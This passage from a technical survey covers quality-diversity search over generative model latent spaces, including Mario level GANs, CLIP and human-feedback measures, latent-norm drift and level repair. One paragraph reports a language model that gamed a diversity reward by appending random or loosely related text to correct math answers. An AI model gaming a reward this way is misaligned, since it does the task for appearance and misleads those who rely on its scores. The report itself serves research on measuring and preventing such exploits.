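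Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN on 15 original Mario levels to turn 32 numbers into a scene 56 tiles wide and 16 high, with 17 types of tile. The objective was how far across the scene an A* agent got, as a fraction of the width, so every scene the agent finished scored 1.0. This objective covers only playability, so the designer expresses any other preferences through the measures.

Fontaine and colleagues compared random sampling, CMA-ES, MAP-Elites with and without the line operator, and CMA-ME. Each algorithm ran 20 times on each of three sets of measures, with 10,000 evaluations per run. That made 300 runs of about seven hours each. Random sampling drew latent vectors from the standard normal distribution used to train the GAN. CMA-ME had five improvement emitters with batches of 37, so each emitter updated about 54 times per run. Random sampling and CMA-ES ignore the measures,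 so the researchers sorted their outputs into the same grid for comparison.

The first set of measures describes the scene itself, using the number of enemies and the number of "sky tiles", which are objects such as blocks and coins above a certain height. The grid had 3,926 cells, one for each combination of 0 to 150 sky tiles and 0 to 25 enemies.

| Algorithm | Coverage | Playable share of filled cells | Playable share of all cells | QD-score |
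|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.1% | 75.3% | 8.35% | 385.1 |
| CMA-ES | 8.0% | 93.0% | 7.44% | 308.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4% | 78.1% | 15.15% | 692.5 |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 18.9% | 81.0% | 15.31% | 682.7 |
| CMA-ME | 21.5% | 76.1% | 16.35% | 776.8 |

CMA-ES looks best in the second column because it filled so few cells. The agent could finish 292 of the roughly 314 scenes it found, compared with 642 of roughly 844 for CMA-ME. CMA-ME's percentage is lower because, in about 200 cells, it had only a scene the agent couldn't finish. CMA-ES probably never reached most of those cells. The playable share of the whole grid is a fairer comparison, and by that measure even random sampling beat CMA-ES.

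The line operator made little difference here, which Fontaine and colleagues attribute to low similarity among the elites' latent vectors.

### Measures the generator can barely reach

Counting tiles can be misleading. In one scene with many sky tiles, the agent ran to the exit without reaching most of them. Fontaine and colleagues therefore tried a second set of measures, which records eight yes-or-no events during play. These are whether the agent jumps, jumps high, jumps far, stomps on an enemy, kills an enemy with a shell, collects a mushroom, or collects a coin, and whether an enemy falls out of the scene. Together they give 2⁸ = 256 cells.

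Coverage was 8.9% for random sampling, 8.3% for CMA-ES, 8.8% for MAP-Elites, 8.2% for MAP-Elites with the line operator and 9.4% for CMA-ME. The QD-scores were also close together, from 18.9 to 21.6. Even the highest coverage was only about 24 cells.

The main reason is the agent, which heads for the right edge as fast as it can without trying to score points. It runs past coins and avoids enemies where possible. When it played the human-made levels, they covered only 20 of the 256 cells, and it never collected a mushroom or a coin. A GAN that imitates those levels is unlikely to produce scenes that force such an agent to collect either.

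The grid also contains 96 cells that no level could fill, because they record a high jump or a long jump but no jump. This limits coverage to 62.5% for any generator and any agent. These measures depend on the player as well as the scene, so an agent that went after coins might raise coverage without any change to the GAN.

### Similarity to human-made scenes

The third set of measures compares each generated scene with two human-made scenes in different styles. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare how often small tile patterns occur. A divergence of zero means the generated scene and the human-made one contain the same patterns in the same proportions. The grid had 60 × 60 cells and covered divergences from 0 to 4.5 on each axis.

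| Algorithm | Coverage | Playable share of filled cells | Playable share of all cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 12.5% | 40.8% | 5.10% | 331.5 |
| CMA-ES | 7.5% | 54.8% | 4.11% | 210.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 15.5% | 64.4% | 9.98% | 485.6 |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 15.4% | 66.1% | 10.18% | 488.0 |
| CMA-ME | 17.4% | 63.7% | 11.08% | 551.3 |

CMA-ME again had the highest coverage and QD-score. The scenes in the corners of its archive were quite different from one another. One close to both human-made scenes combined ground with gaps to jump over, while one far from the first human-made scene and close to the second had no ground. The scene farthest from both had tiles and enemies that appear in neither.

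### Whether people see the differences

A difference in a measure is useful to a designer only if players notice it. In two online studies, Fontaine and colleagues tested whether players notice such differences. Each study used ten scenes spread evenly over an archive from CMA-ME.

In the first study, 91 people with at least intermediate gaming experience watched videos of the agent playing scenes from the sky-tile archive and rated how hard each scene would be for a human, from 1 to 7. Both measures predicted the ratings, with regression coefficients of 4.35 for sky tiles (t = 11.56) and 0.94 for enemies (t = 2.48) after each measure was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Enemies probably had a weaker effect because the agent mostly ignored them and most participants said they had judged by the frequency and length of the jumps. The paper gives p = 0.001 for enemies, but a t-value of 2.48 corresponds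 to about 0.013, so the evidence for that effect is weaker than reported.

In the second study, 86 people rated how closely scenes from the third archive resembled each human-made scene. Ratings fell as the divergence rose, with coefficients of −1.24 for the first scene (t = −10.97) and −0.40 for the second (t = −8.84).

So people perceive both kinds of difference, at least between scenes from widely separated cells. The studies don't show whether anyone can tell neighbouring cells apart. The hundreds of ratings also cover only ten scenes per study, and a level may seem easier or harder to someone watching an agent play it than to someone playing it.

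### Three rules for choosing measures

The generator must be able to reach most of each measure's range. A quick test is to compute the measures for the training examples and a few thousand random outputs before starting a search. Values outside those observed may still be reachable, since a good search goes further than random sampling. But the generator may be unable to produce an event that never happens in the training data, such as the agent collecting a coin.

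The measures must also mean something to the user. Distance between latent vectors is unsuitable because it doesn't indicate how the images differ, as Chang, Fontaine and colleagues point out in *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (2023).

Finally, a measure must not restate the objective. If a designer used the agent's progress as both the score and a measure, every scene in the column for 50% progress would score about 0.5, leaving almost nothing to optimize there, and much of the archive would be reserved for scenes the agent fails to finish. Likewise, a classifier's confidence would be a poor measure in a search that tries to lower it. Some correlation between a measure and the objective is harmless and can be informative. For example, if scenes with more enemies are harder to finish, comparing the best scores across columns shows how much playability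 falls as enemies are added.

Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* that earlier systematic studies found that the alignment between quality and measures affects how well the algorithms perform. Plotting the objective against each measure for a random sample is therefore worthwhile.

### What bounds and resolution do to the figures

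Fontaine and colleagues set the bounds of their grids to roughly the lowest and highest values the algorithms reached in an initial run. Coverage is the share of cells filled in the rectangle between those extremes, but many combinations of values inside it may be impossible. A scene with 150 sky tiles and 25 enemies, for example, might be impossible even if each number is possible separately.

Widening the grid's bounds lowers coverage even if the scenes stay the same. If the grid had allowed up to 51 enemies, it would have had 7,852 cells. The same 844 scenes from CMA-ME would have covered 10.8% of the grid instead of 21.5%, with the same QD-score. Bounds that are too narrow leave out the most unusual outputs or crowd them into the edge cells.

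Coarser cells usually raise coverage. Merging the sky-tile columns in pairs would leave 1,976 cells. If every cell CMA-ME filled merged with another filled cell, about 422 merged cells would be occupied and coverage would stay at 21%. If none did, coverage would double to 43%. The QD-score could fall by up to half, because each merged cell would keep only its best scene.

The CMA-ES results show a similar effect in real data. CMA-ES ignores the measures, so its runs for the three grids differ only by chance, but the playable share of its filled cells was 93.0% for tiles, 89.6% for events and 54.8% for similarity. An unplayable scene isn't counted if it falls in the same cell as a playable one, which probably happened less often in the similarity grid. It is therefore meaningful to compare algorithms within one grid, but mostly not to compare results between grids.

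The cells don't have to be equally wide. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a search for varied texts in which a language model computes the measures. For an opinion piece, the program asks the model whether the text is positive or negative and uses the log probability of the answer as the measure. Equal steps in this number didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, so the cells are narrower towards the ends of the range. Inspection of the texts suggested that these cells matched human perception better.

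### Measures from text prompts

Many properties, such as a person's apparent age in a photograph, are hard to compute with a formula. CLIP can provide an approximate measure from a description, as it did in the face searches with CMA-MAE. Chang and colleagues used it to search StyleGAN2 for a balanced set of faces, defining each measure by two opposed prompts:

m(z) = cos(G(z), t₁) − cos(G(z), t₂).

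Here G(z) is the generated image, t₁ and t₂ are the prompts, and cos is the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a text. If a face has a similarity of 0.26 to "A person with dark skin" and 0.23 to "A person with light skin", the measure is 0.03. The subtraction helps cancel what both prompts have in common, such as the presence of a person. The other three measures contrasted feminine with masculine, short with long hair, and people in their 20s with people in their 50s.

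Chang and colleagues checked the 50,000 images with classifiers that were trained on labelled photographs and not used in the search. The classifiers labelled 25.2% of the faces as dark-skinned, compared with 9.4% for random sampling, and 45.7% as old, compared with 37.0%. This is good evidence that the prompts captured much of what they describe.

Prompts need careful wording, both in the measures and in the objective. In a simpler test with coloured shapes, the measures changed more abruptly and the grid was harder to cover with short prompts such as "red" and "blue" than with fuller descriptions. With "young" and "old" as prompts, the search often produced children and very old people, so Chang and colleagues switched to specific decades. In the objective, "well-lit" produced lighter skin as well as brighter images, and "photorealistic" made faces look more like illustrations.

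The search can also reduce variety in properties that were not chosen as measures. The share of faces looking straight at the camera rose from 54.5% to 68.0%, while the share in profile fell from 12.6% to 5.8%. Sparse regions of the archive are hard to interpret. Few images matched both "dark skin" and "feminine", which may reflect what StyleGAN2 can generate, an association in CLIP, or both.

### Measures learned from data and from people

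Another option is to derive measures from the outputs. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of outputs varies most, and an autoencoder is a network that compresses each output into a few numbers and reconstructs the output from them. Jónsson and colleagues used both to search for synthetic sounds and retrained them as the search found new ones. The resulting collections were more diverse than those from hand-picked acoustic measures, and PCA worked best. However, they judged diversity by distances between audio features, and the learned measures summarize such features, so the test may favour the learned measures. For agents that act in an environment, *AutoQD* (2025) derives measures from the states each agent visits and the actions it takes, then passes these measures to CMA-MAE.

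The direction of greatest variation may not be one that people care about. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, therefore learn the measures from judgements of similarity. For images, the method works like this:

1. Generate some images and use CLIP to turn each into a list of 512 features.
2. Show a person three images and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first.
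3. Train a linear projection that reduces the 512 features to two numbers, so that images people find similar end up close together.
4. Run MAP-Elites with these two numbers as the measures.
5. Collect new judgements on images from the archive, retrain the projection, re-sort the archive and continue.

If the person picks the second image, the loss for step 3 is

L = max(0, c + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

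where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the projected images, D is the distance between two of them and c is a margin. With c = 1, D(z₁, z₂) = 2.0 and D(z₁, z₃) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the third image is at least one unit farther from the first than the second image is. Ding and colleagues trained the projection at the start and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, each time with a quarter of the judgements. The early judgements concern random and mostly poor outputs, so they may say little about the better ones found later.

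They first tested the method on two tasks with a known correct measure: the position of a robot arm's tip and the final position of a robot in a maze. A program simulated the human judgements, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze, by comparing true positions. The table shows how much of the grid of true positions each search covered, counting either everything it produced or only the archive it kept. AURORA is an earlier method that learns measures without human judgements. In these tests it used an autoencoder that it retrained during the search.

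| Measures | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| Human feedback, four rounds | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| Human feedback, first round only | 62.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 24.4% |
| AURORA | 63.2% | 18.9% | 46.7% | 22.8% |

The search with repeated feedback found almost as much as a search given the true measures, but its final archive kept much less of what it found. In the maze, that archive covered about half as many positions as the archive from the true measures. The learned projection put robots with different final positions in the same cell, which kept only one of them. Anyone using learned measures should therefore store every output, or at least keep a second archive with other measures.

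Ding and colleagues also reversed some of the arm judgements at random. Reversing 5% left the QD-score for everything found almost unchanged. Reversing 20% lowered it from 72.5 to 62.6 out of 100, which was still higher than the score with one round of perfect judgements. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out, a bias shared by all the judges would remain.

The image experiments searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using 100 prompts, each naming a single subject. The objective was CLIP's rating of how well an image matched the prompt. DreamSim, a model of image similarity trained on human judgements, supplied 10,000 judgements in place of people. The comparison method generated the same number of random images and kept the 400 that matched the prompt best. The average distance between images was 0.517 for the search and 0.405 for the comparison, with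 similar CLIP scores. But DreamSim also computed this distance, so the search was in effect trained on the same measure used to evaluate it.

The human ratings are more convincing. In a blind comparison, raters judged the search's images more diverse in 66.7% of responses and the other set more diverse in 24.8%. Preferences were closer, with 58.4% for the search's images and 31.9% for the other set. The comparison method selected images only for how well they matched the prompt, so they could be expected to lack diversity. For "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most people saw more diversity in the search's images, but more than half preferred the other set. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method, also combined with MAP-Elites, and reports that its learned measures agree with human requirements better than measures learned from data alone.

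### Many measures, and measures given by example

A grid with ten divisions per measure has 100 cells for two measures and ten billion for ten measures. The usual remedy is to limit the number of cells by placing a fixed number of points in the space of measures and assigning each output to the nearest point. But each cell is then large, so many different outputs fall into the same one.

Large cells are a problem for CMA-MAE, which ranks candidates by how far their scores exceed the threshold of their cell. Two candidates with equal scores in the same cell tie, even if one is much closer to unexplored regions. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, ran CMA-MAE on the sphere benchmark with ten measures and 10,000 cells. Eventually, the 540 candidates in each iteration landed in only about 30 cells.

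Discount Model Search replaces the separate thresholds with a small neural network, the discount model, that predicts a threshold d(m) for any measure values m. The predictions vary smoothly, so candidates in the same cell can receive different ones. The search works as follows:

1. Train the network to predict the minimum score everywhere, since nothing has been explored yet.
2. Let the emitters propose candidates, and rank each by its improvement f − d(m).
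3. Insert the candidates into an ordinary archive and update the emitters from the ranking.
4. For each candidate that scored above its prediction, set a new training target of (1 − α)d(m) + αf. For the others, keep the current prediction as the target.
5. Add the centres of some empty cells to the training data, with the minimum score as their target.
6. Retrain the network and return to step 2.

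The targets in step 4 follow CMA-MAE's threshold rule. On the sphere benchmark with 100-dimensional vectors, average coverage over 20 runs was:

| Number of measures | Discount Model Search | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites with line operator | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 60.4% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 89.2% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 9.1% | 65.9% | 35.6% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 24.2% | 55.8% | 40.9% |

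Part of the gap may come from restarts. With ten measures, Tjanaka and colleagues restarted the emitters of Discount Model Search every 100 iterations, but not those of CMA-MAE. On a flat objective, these restarts raised the QD-score of Discount Model Search from 2,064 to 7,982. CMA-MAE scored 1,555 without restarts, so they probably account for much of the difference there.

Tjanaka and colleagues suspect that the restarts matter because an emitter can exploit the network by producing nearly the same outputs and shifting them slightly each time the prediction rises. This would work because a space with many measures always has another nearby spot with a low prediction. Without the empty cells in step 5, the network predicted high values in regions the search had never visited, so those regions looked finished and the archive stayed almost empty. Small prediction errors may also disturb the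 ranking when the objective needs fine adjustment. All of these errors can misdirect the search, but they don't put outputs in the wrong cells, because the archive uses the actual measures.

Handling many measures also lets users specify diversity by example. The user supplies a set of images, each image becomes the centre of a cell, and the archive keeps the best output for each cell. In one test, the search arranged 30 triangles to resemble 1,000 pictures of clothing. Discount Model Search covered 72.3% of the pictures, compared with 63.9% for CMA-MAE. When the pictures were of handwritten digits, every algorithm covered more than 98%.

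A harder test used StyleGAN3 to generate faces of hikers suited to 10,000 landscape photographs, with CLIP matching each face to its closest landscape. Discount Model Search filled 377 cells, or 3.77%, and CMA-MAE filled 1.56%. The images included people in thick jackets for mountains and lighter clothes for beaches. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled more cells, 5.1% and 7.5%, but only by using latent vectors far outside StyleGAN3's training distribution, which gave them large negative QD-scores. If a landscape is never the closest match to any face, its cell stays empty however long the search runs, so the rule about reachable measures also applies to examples.

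Training the network makes runs slower. With two measures on the sphere, a run took 398 seconds, compared with 121 for CMA-MAE. In the hiker test the difference was only about 1%, because generating and scoring the images took most of the time.

Tjanaka and colleagues suggest choosing the method whose input is easiest to provide. Examples suit properties that are hard to express as a number, such as "where the hiker is". If no suitable collection of examples exists, a prompt or a set of human judgements may take less work.

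### When the measure is wrong

A learned measure can be wrong in the same ways as a learned scorer, and the search can exploit those errors too. An output that CLIP wrongly measures as unusual fills an empty cell and stays there until the search finds a higher-scoring output for that cell. Coverage includes these wrongly filled cells, so it overstates variety. Cells at the extremes are probably the most affected, because genuine examples that could replace a misplaced output are rare there.

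*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a language model that was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems and for diversity among its responses. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which raised its diversity score. When the researchers gave less credit for diversity to responses that had little to do with the question, the model added superficially related text instead. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response rather than only the final answer. The experiment did not use an archive, but an archive search with the same diversity score would favour the same kind of padding.

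An independent check helps only if it doesn't share the measure's errors. The face classifiers of Chang and colleagues are a good example of such a check. In the hiker test, by contrast, CLIP supplied most of the objective, matched faces to landscapes and provided the inputs to the discount model. A single error in CLIP could therefore both raise a face's score and put the face in the wrong cell.

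Errors in the measure matter most in a search for a classifier's failures. If the measure and the classifier misread the same images, one weakness can fill many cells and look like several different ones. Measuring the elites again with an unrelated model takes only one evaluation per filled cell, and people can check a sample of the elites.

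## Choosing the generator and keeping its outputs valid

The generator determines which outputs a search can find and how many of them are valid. Searching its latent space avoids most of the nonsensical outputs that a direct search over pixels, tiles or network weights would have to evaluate, but it also limits the archive to what the generator can make.

### What latent search gains

In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) measured the gain on simulated robots. A robot's policy is a network that reads the robot's state and picks its next action. They compared a search over the roughly 20,000 weights of a small policy network with BFM-QD, which searches over 50 numbers that steer a behavioural foundation model. This model is a policy trained in advance on recorded movements, without any reward. Its weights stay fixed during the search,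 and changing the 50 numbers changes its behaviour.

Every search used 200,000 evaluations and a 50 × 50 archive. The table shows QD-scores averaged over five runs and rescaled so that the worst result on each task is 0 and the best is 1. In Walker, a two-legged robot earns reward continuously for moving or jumping. In Cube, an arm must handle a cube, and some tasks reward only a completed placement.

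| Method | What it searches | Walker | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | policy weights | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| MAP-Elites, pretrained start | policy weights | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| DDE-Elites | policy weights and a 50-number code learned from the archive | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| DDE-Elites, pretrained start | the same | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| BFM-QD with MAP-Elites | 50 latent variables of the pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.58 |

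A random change to the weights often leaves a walking robot walking, but it almost never produces the sequence of reaching for a cube, gripping it and lifting it. The gap between searching weights and searching latent vectors was also large for a four-legged robot in a maze. On a task that rewarded low energy use, with the robot's position as the measures, MAP-Elites had a QD-score of 6 over weights and 3,406 over latent vectors. The two searches performed about equally well on HalfCheetah, an easier running robot, so the claim that BFM-QD consistently beats weight search is too strong for easy tasks.

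The other rows help explain the gain. DDE-Elites also uses a compact code, but learns it from policies already in the archive, which are poor on a hard task. The pretrained versions used the same recorded data as the foundation model and still did badly on Cube. Bendib and colleagues also drew 10,000 random latent vectors without any search. In every environment, these covered more cells than 10,000 random sets of weights. An untrained copy of the model did much worse than the trained one. The advantage therefore comes from what the model learned, and a small number of dimensions is not enough by itself.

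A good latent space is also smooth, meaning that a small step changes the decoded output only slightly. Blending two elites helped the search in the foundation model's latent space but gave no consistent improvement when the search was over weights. But not all latent spaces are smooth. Rakicevic, Cully and Kormushev (2020), in *Policy Manifold Search for Improving Diversity-based Neuroevolution*, learned a latent space from policy weights and found that a small latent step could change the decoded policy a great deal. They scaled each step using the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its local rates of change. Without this correction, the search was almost random.

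### What the generator cannot make

Bendib and colleagues describe the fixed model as a "hard ceiling" on behaviour. This limit depends on the training data. In the maze, models trained on random exploration produced better archives than models trained on expert runs, and results got worse as the share of expert data rose. Experts follow a few good routes, so their data contain less variety. The type of model also mattered. With CMA-ME on the energy task, one foundation model gave a QD-score of 3,657 and another gave 274.

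When a small set of parameters can describe the output, searching them directly can be better than searching a latent space. In *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021) drew closed shapes from 16 parameters that placed eight control points. They then trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on 512 such shapes and used its decoder to generate images from latent vectors. They ran the same quality-diversity search ten times over the parameters and ten times over the latent vectors, with symmetry as the objective. Searching the parameters gave more diverse shapes, even when the VAE had 32 latent variables, but searching the latent vectors gave more symmetrical ones.

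Hagg and colleagues found a possible reason in a separate test, in which they left certain sizes and rotations out of the VAE's training data. The VAE reproduced shapes outside its training range less accurately than omitted shapes within that range. They recommend searching explicit parameters when they are available and using the latent space to measure similarity.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their direct search spaces differ in how many candidates are valid. Any values of the 16 parameters draw a proper closed shape, so the VAE had no invalid shapes to remove and could only narrow the range. Nearly every setting of the 20,000 policy weights, however, is useless for lifting a cube. A quick way to choose is to draw a few hundred random candidates from both the direct space and the latent space and count how many are valid. If many from the direct space are valid,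 the effort a generator saves probably won't justify the variety it loses.

### Why searches drift

Most generators learn from latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length of such a vector is ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²). Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. For the 32 variables of the Mario generator, √d is 5.7 and about 95% of random vectors have lengths between 4.3 and 7.0. For 512 variables, √d is 22.6 and the spread is about the same.

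Nearly all training vectors thus lie in a thin shell around the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but so little volume lies nearby that random samples almost never land there. *P-Flow* (2026), a method for reconstructing images, warns that optimizing without accounting for this shell often produces unrealistic or blurry results.

Mutation pushes vectors out of the shell even without selection pressure. Random noise in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector it changes, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths add. After k mutations with step size σ, the expected squared length is d(1 + kσ²). Fontaine and colleagues started CMA-ES on Mario scenes with a step size of 0.5. Mutations of that size would raise the squared length from 32 to 40 after one step and to 112 after ten. The length would then be 10.6, about seven standard deviations too long.

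Selection can make this worse, because distorted outputs often have unusual measures and fill empty cells. A scorer may also rate them wrongly if its training data included nothing similar. *InpaintSLat* (2026) fills in missing parts of 3D objects by adjusting a latent vector. With more optimization steps, the newly generated region became more distorted, although the part being optimized still matched its target.

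### Penalties, projection and truncation

A norm penalty lowers the score of vectors with atypical lengths, for example by using f(z) − λ(‖z‖ − √d)² as the objective. Projection moves each candidate back to the sphere of radius √d by replacing z with √d · z/‖z‖. Truncation pulls a vector towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Here w̄ is the mean latent vector and ψ is between 0 and 1. The usual letter is w because StyleGAN models first convert z into an intermediate vector w, then truncate w.

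Suppose a generator has four latent variables with a mean of zero, and a search proposes (3, 0, 4, 0) with a score of 0.9. Its length is 5, while √d is 2. With λ = 0.05 and ψ = 0.6, the remedies give:

| Remedy | Vector | Length | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.9 |
| Norm penalty | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.9 − 0.05 × 3² = 0.45 |
| Projection | (1.2, 0, 1.6, 0) | 2 | recomputed from the new output |
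| Truncation | (1.8, 0, 2.4, 0) | 3 | recomputed from the new output |

The penalty only makes the search less likely to keep an output, without changing the output itself. That may not be enough for MAP-Elites, which accepts any candidate into an empty cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis penalized latent vectors by their length in their StyleGAN2 test, but both versions of MAP-Elites still drifted away. Their QD-scores were −937 and −237, on a scale where 100 means a full archive of images at the target score. A minimum score for entry, like the starting threshold in CMA-MAE, would keep such low-scoring images out.

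Projection is stricter, and Bendib and colleagues applied it after every mutation because their model had been trained only on vectors on the sphere. In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, Wang and Ponce (2022) built SphereCMA, an optimizer that searches on a sphere and was competitive with ordinary CMA-ES. They report on their project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, that the covariance updates didn't seem to help in their setting, so SphereCMA explores equally in all directions along the sphere. The archive should store the projected vector. If the stored vectors keep growing and only the generator's input is rescaled, a step of fixed size changes the vector's direction less and less, and the search slows down.

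Blending elites, by contrast, shortens the latent vector. The midpoint of two independent 32-dimensional samples has a length of about 4 instead of 5.7. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (2025) corrects this for latent spaces on a sphere by rescaling the combined vector, as Bendib and colleagues did. *EvolGAN* (2020) avoids drift by keeping each evolved vector near its random starting point. This suits retouching one image, but it would prevent a search from filling a broad archive.

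The right radius isn't always √d. In *A Scalable Vector Graphics Latent Space* (Zini, Frigieri and Baraldi, 2026), the trained encoder's 1,024-dimensional vectors had a mean length of 214.9, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Projecting them to a radius of √1,024 = 32 would shrink them to about 15% of their usual length. For a learned encoder, the user can find a suitable radius by encoding some training examples and measuring the lengths of the resulting vectors.

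A vector with the correct length isn't necessarily typical either. A 32-dimensional vector with one coordinate of 5.66 and 31 zeros has the right length, but its kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, is about 30, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. *InpaintSLat* therefore penalizes deviations from the normal distribution's mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds a test for patterns in the order of the coordinates, which those four statistics don't detect.

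Truncation shrinks ordinary vectors as well as extreme ones, so it reduces variety throughout. It also sets no outer limit, because a search that moves w freely can undo a ψ of 0.6 by going 1.67 times as far from the mean. The search therefore also needs a bound on w.

### How much truncation helps

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tests truncation on images meant to fool classifiers. It uses StyleGAN2 generators for the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects and animals). The main method, style mixing, blends an image's latent vector with one from a rival class. A binary search finds the smallest amount of blending that changes the classifier's answer while the image stays similar to the original.

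For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that changed the classifier's prediction. Two people who did not know which setting had produced each image then judged whether it was still a valid example of its original class. The diversity measure is the average perceptual distance between the valid images.

| Dataset | Truncation | Judged valid | Diversity | Starting vectors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
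| MNIST | none | 44% | 0.194 | 504 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 455 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 448 |
| MNIST | adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 161 |
| Fashion MNIST | none | 92% | 0.240 | 431 |
| Fashion MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 96% | 0.166 | 392 |
| Fashion MNIST | ψ = 0.5 | 100% | 0.170 | 526 |
| Fashion MNIST | adaptive | 88% | 0.214 | 169 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 52% | 0.424 | 275 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 68% | 0.383 | 158 |
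| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.5 | 64% | 0.338 | 118 |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 52% | 0.421 | 255 |

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 raised the number of valid images from 11 to 20 and lowered diversity by about a fifth. With 25 images per setting, this gain is probably real, but the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 is only three images. On Fashion MNIST, nearly all the images were valid without truncation, so truncation mainly reduced diversity.

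The adaptive schedule starts each vector at ψ = 1 and lowers ψ in steps, to no lower than 0.5, until the image passes an automatic check. This recovers vectors that would otherwise be discarded and leaves those that pass at ψ = 1 unchanged. On MNIST, the schedule needed about 11 starting vectors for each valid failure, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6 and 46 without truncation. Twelve of its 15 valid failures came from recovered vectors. It was similarly efficient on Fashion MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10, where a fixed ψ of 0.5 needed the fewest vectors.

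The automatic check requires the classifier under test to recognize the starting image with high confidence, so it discards valid images that the classifier misclassifies from the start, even though these are also failures. The experiment also had no archive. In a quality-diversity search, truncation would probably reduce diversity by leaving cells empty at the edges of the archive, so it makes sense to begin with mild truncation and strengthen it only where people find invalid outputs.

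### Rules the generator does not learn

None of these remedies ensures that a level has a reachable exit. A GAN learns which tiles usually appear together, but one misplaced wall can make a realistic-looking level impossible to finish. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on 50 levels of a simplified Zelda game. A playable level needs exactly one player, one key and one door, walls around the edge, and paths from the player to the key and the door. Of 1,000 random levels from the GAN, 24.3% were playable, but only 12.9% were both playable and unique.

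Their solution is to let the GAN generate freely and then repair each level with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

1. For every position and tile type, a variable is 1 if the tile is there and 0 if it isn't. Each position must have exactly one type.
2. Further constraints set the number of players, keys and doors, and require walls around the edge.
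3. To enforce reachability, the player's position supplies units of flow, and the key and the door must each absorb one. Flow passes between neighbouring positions but cannot leave a wall, so the constraints have a solution only if both paths exist.
4. Among all levels that satisfy the constraints, the solver picks the one with the lowest editing cost. Deleting an object costs 10, and moving it by one tile costs 1.

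Minimizing these costs preserves more of the original design than minimizing the number of changed tiles would. If an enemy stands where the outer wall should be, replacing it with a wall changes only one tile but loses the enemy. Swapping the enemy with a neighbouring wall tile has a lower cost, 2, than replacing it, so the solver chooses the swap.

All the repaired GAN levels were playable, and 85.1% were also unique. Repairing random tiles instead produced levels that were all playable and unique, so the GAN's contribution must be style. The shortest path from the key to the door averaged 12.5 tiles in human-made levels, 8.6 in repaired GAN levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones, so the GAN's gain over random tiles was fairly small. Including a simplified repair step in the GAN's training raised the average to 10.1 tiles, and 74.7% of the resulting levels were playable and unique, but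 training took 55 hours.

### Repair or validity in the objective

The alternative to repair is to reward validity, as Fontaine and colleagues did when they scored Mario scenes by how far an agent got. Nikolaidis gives two reasons to prefer repair. Validity may conflict with what the user wants to optimize, and the search may use much of its budget on invalid scenes. The Mario results fit the second reason, since many of the cells that CMA-ME filled held only an unplayable scene. Repair leaves the objective free for other goals, such as difficulty. It is especially useful in a search for an agent's failures, because an unrepaired level with no exit would also count as a failure. Nikolaidis's group used repair to generate kitchens for the cooking game Overcooked.

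Repair can change the number of enemies or the length of a path, so the program must compute the score and measures after the repair. Zhang and colleagues found that different GAN levels sometimes became identical once repaired, which means some latent steps will not change the result. Repair took an average of 0.13 seconds for a Zelda level and 3.22 seconds for a Pac-Man level. At those rates, repairing 10,000 levels would take about 22 minutes for Zelda and almost nine hours for Pac-Man.

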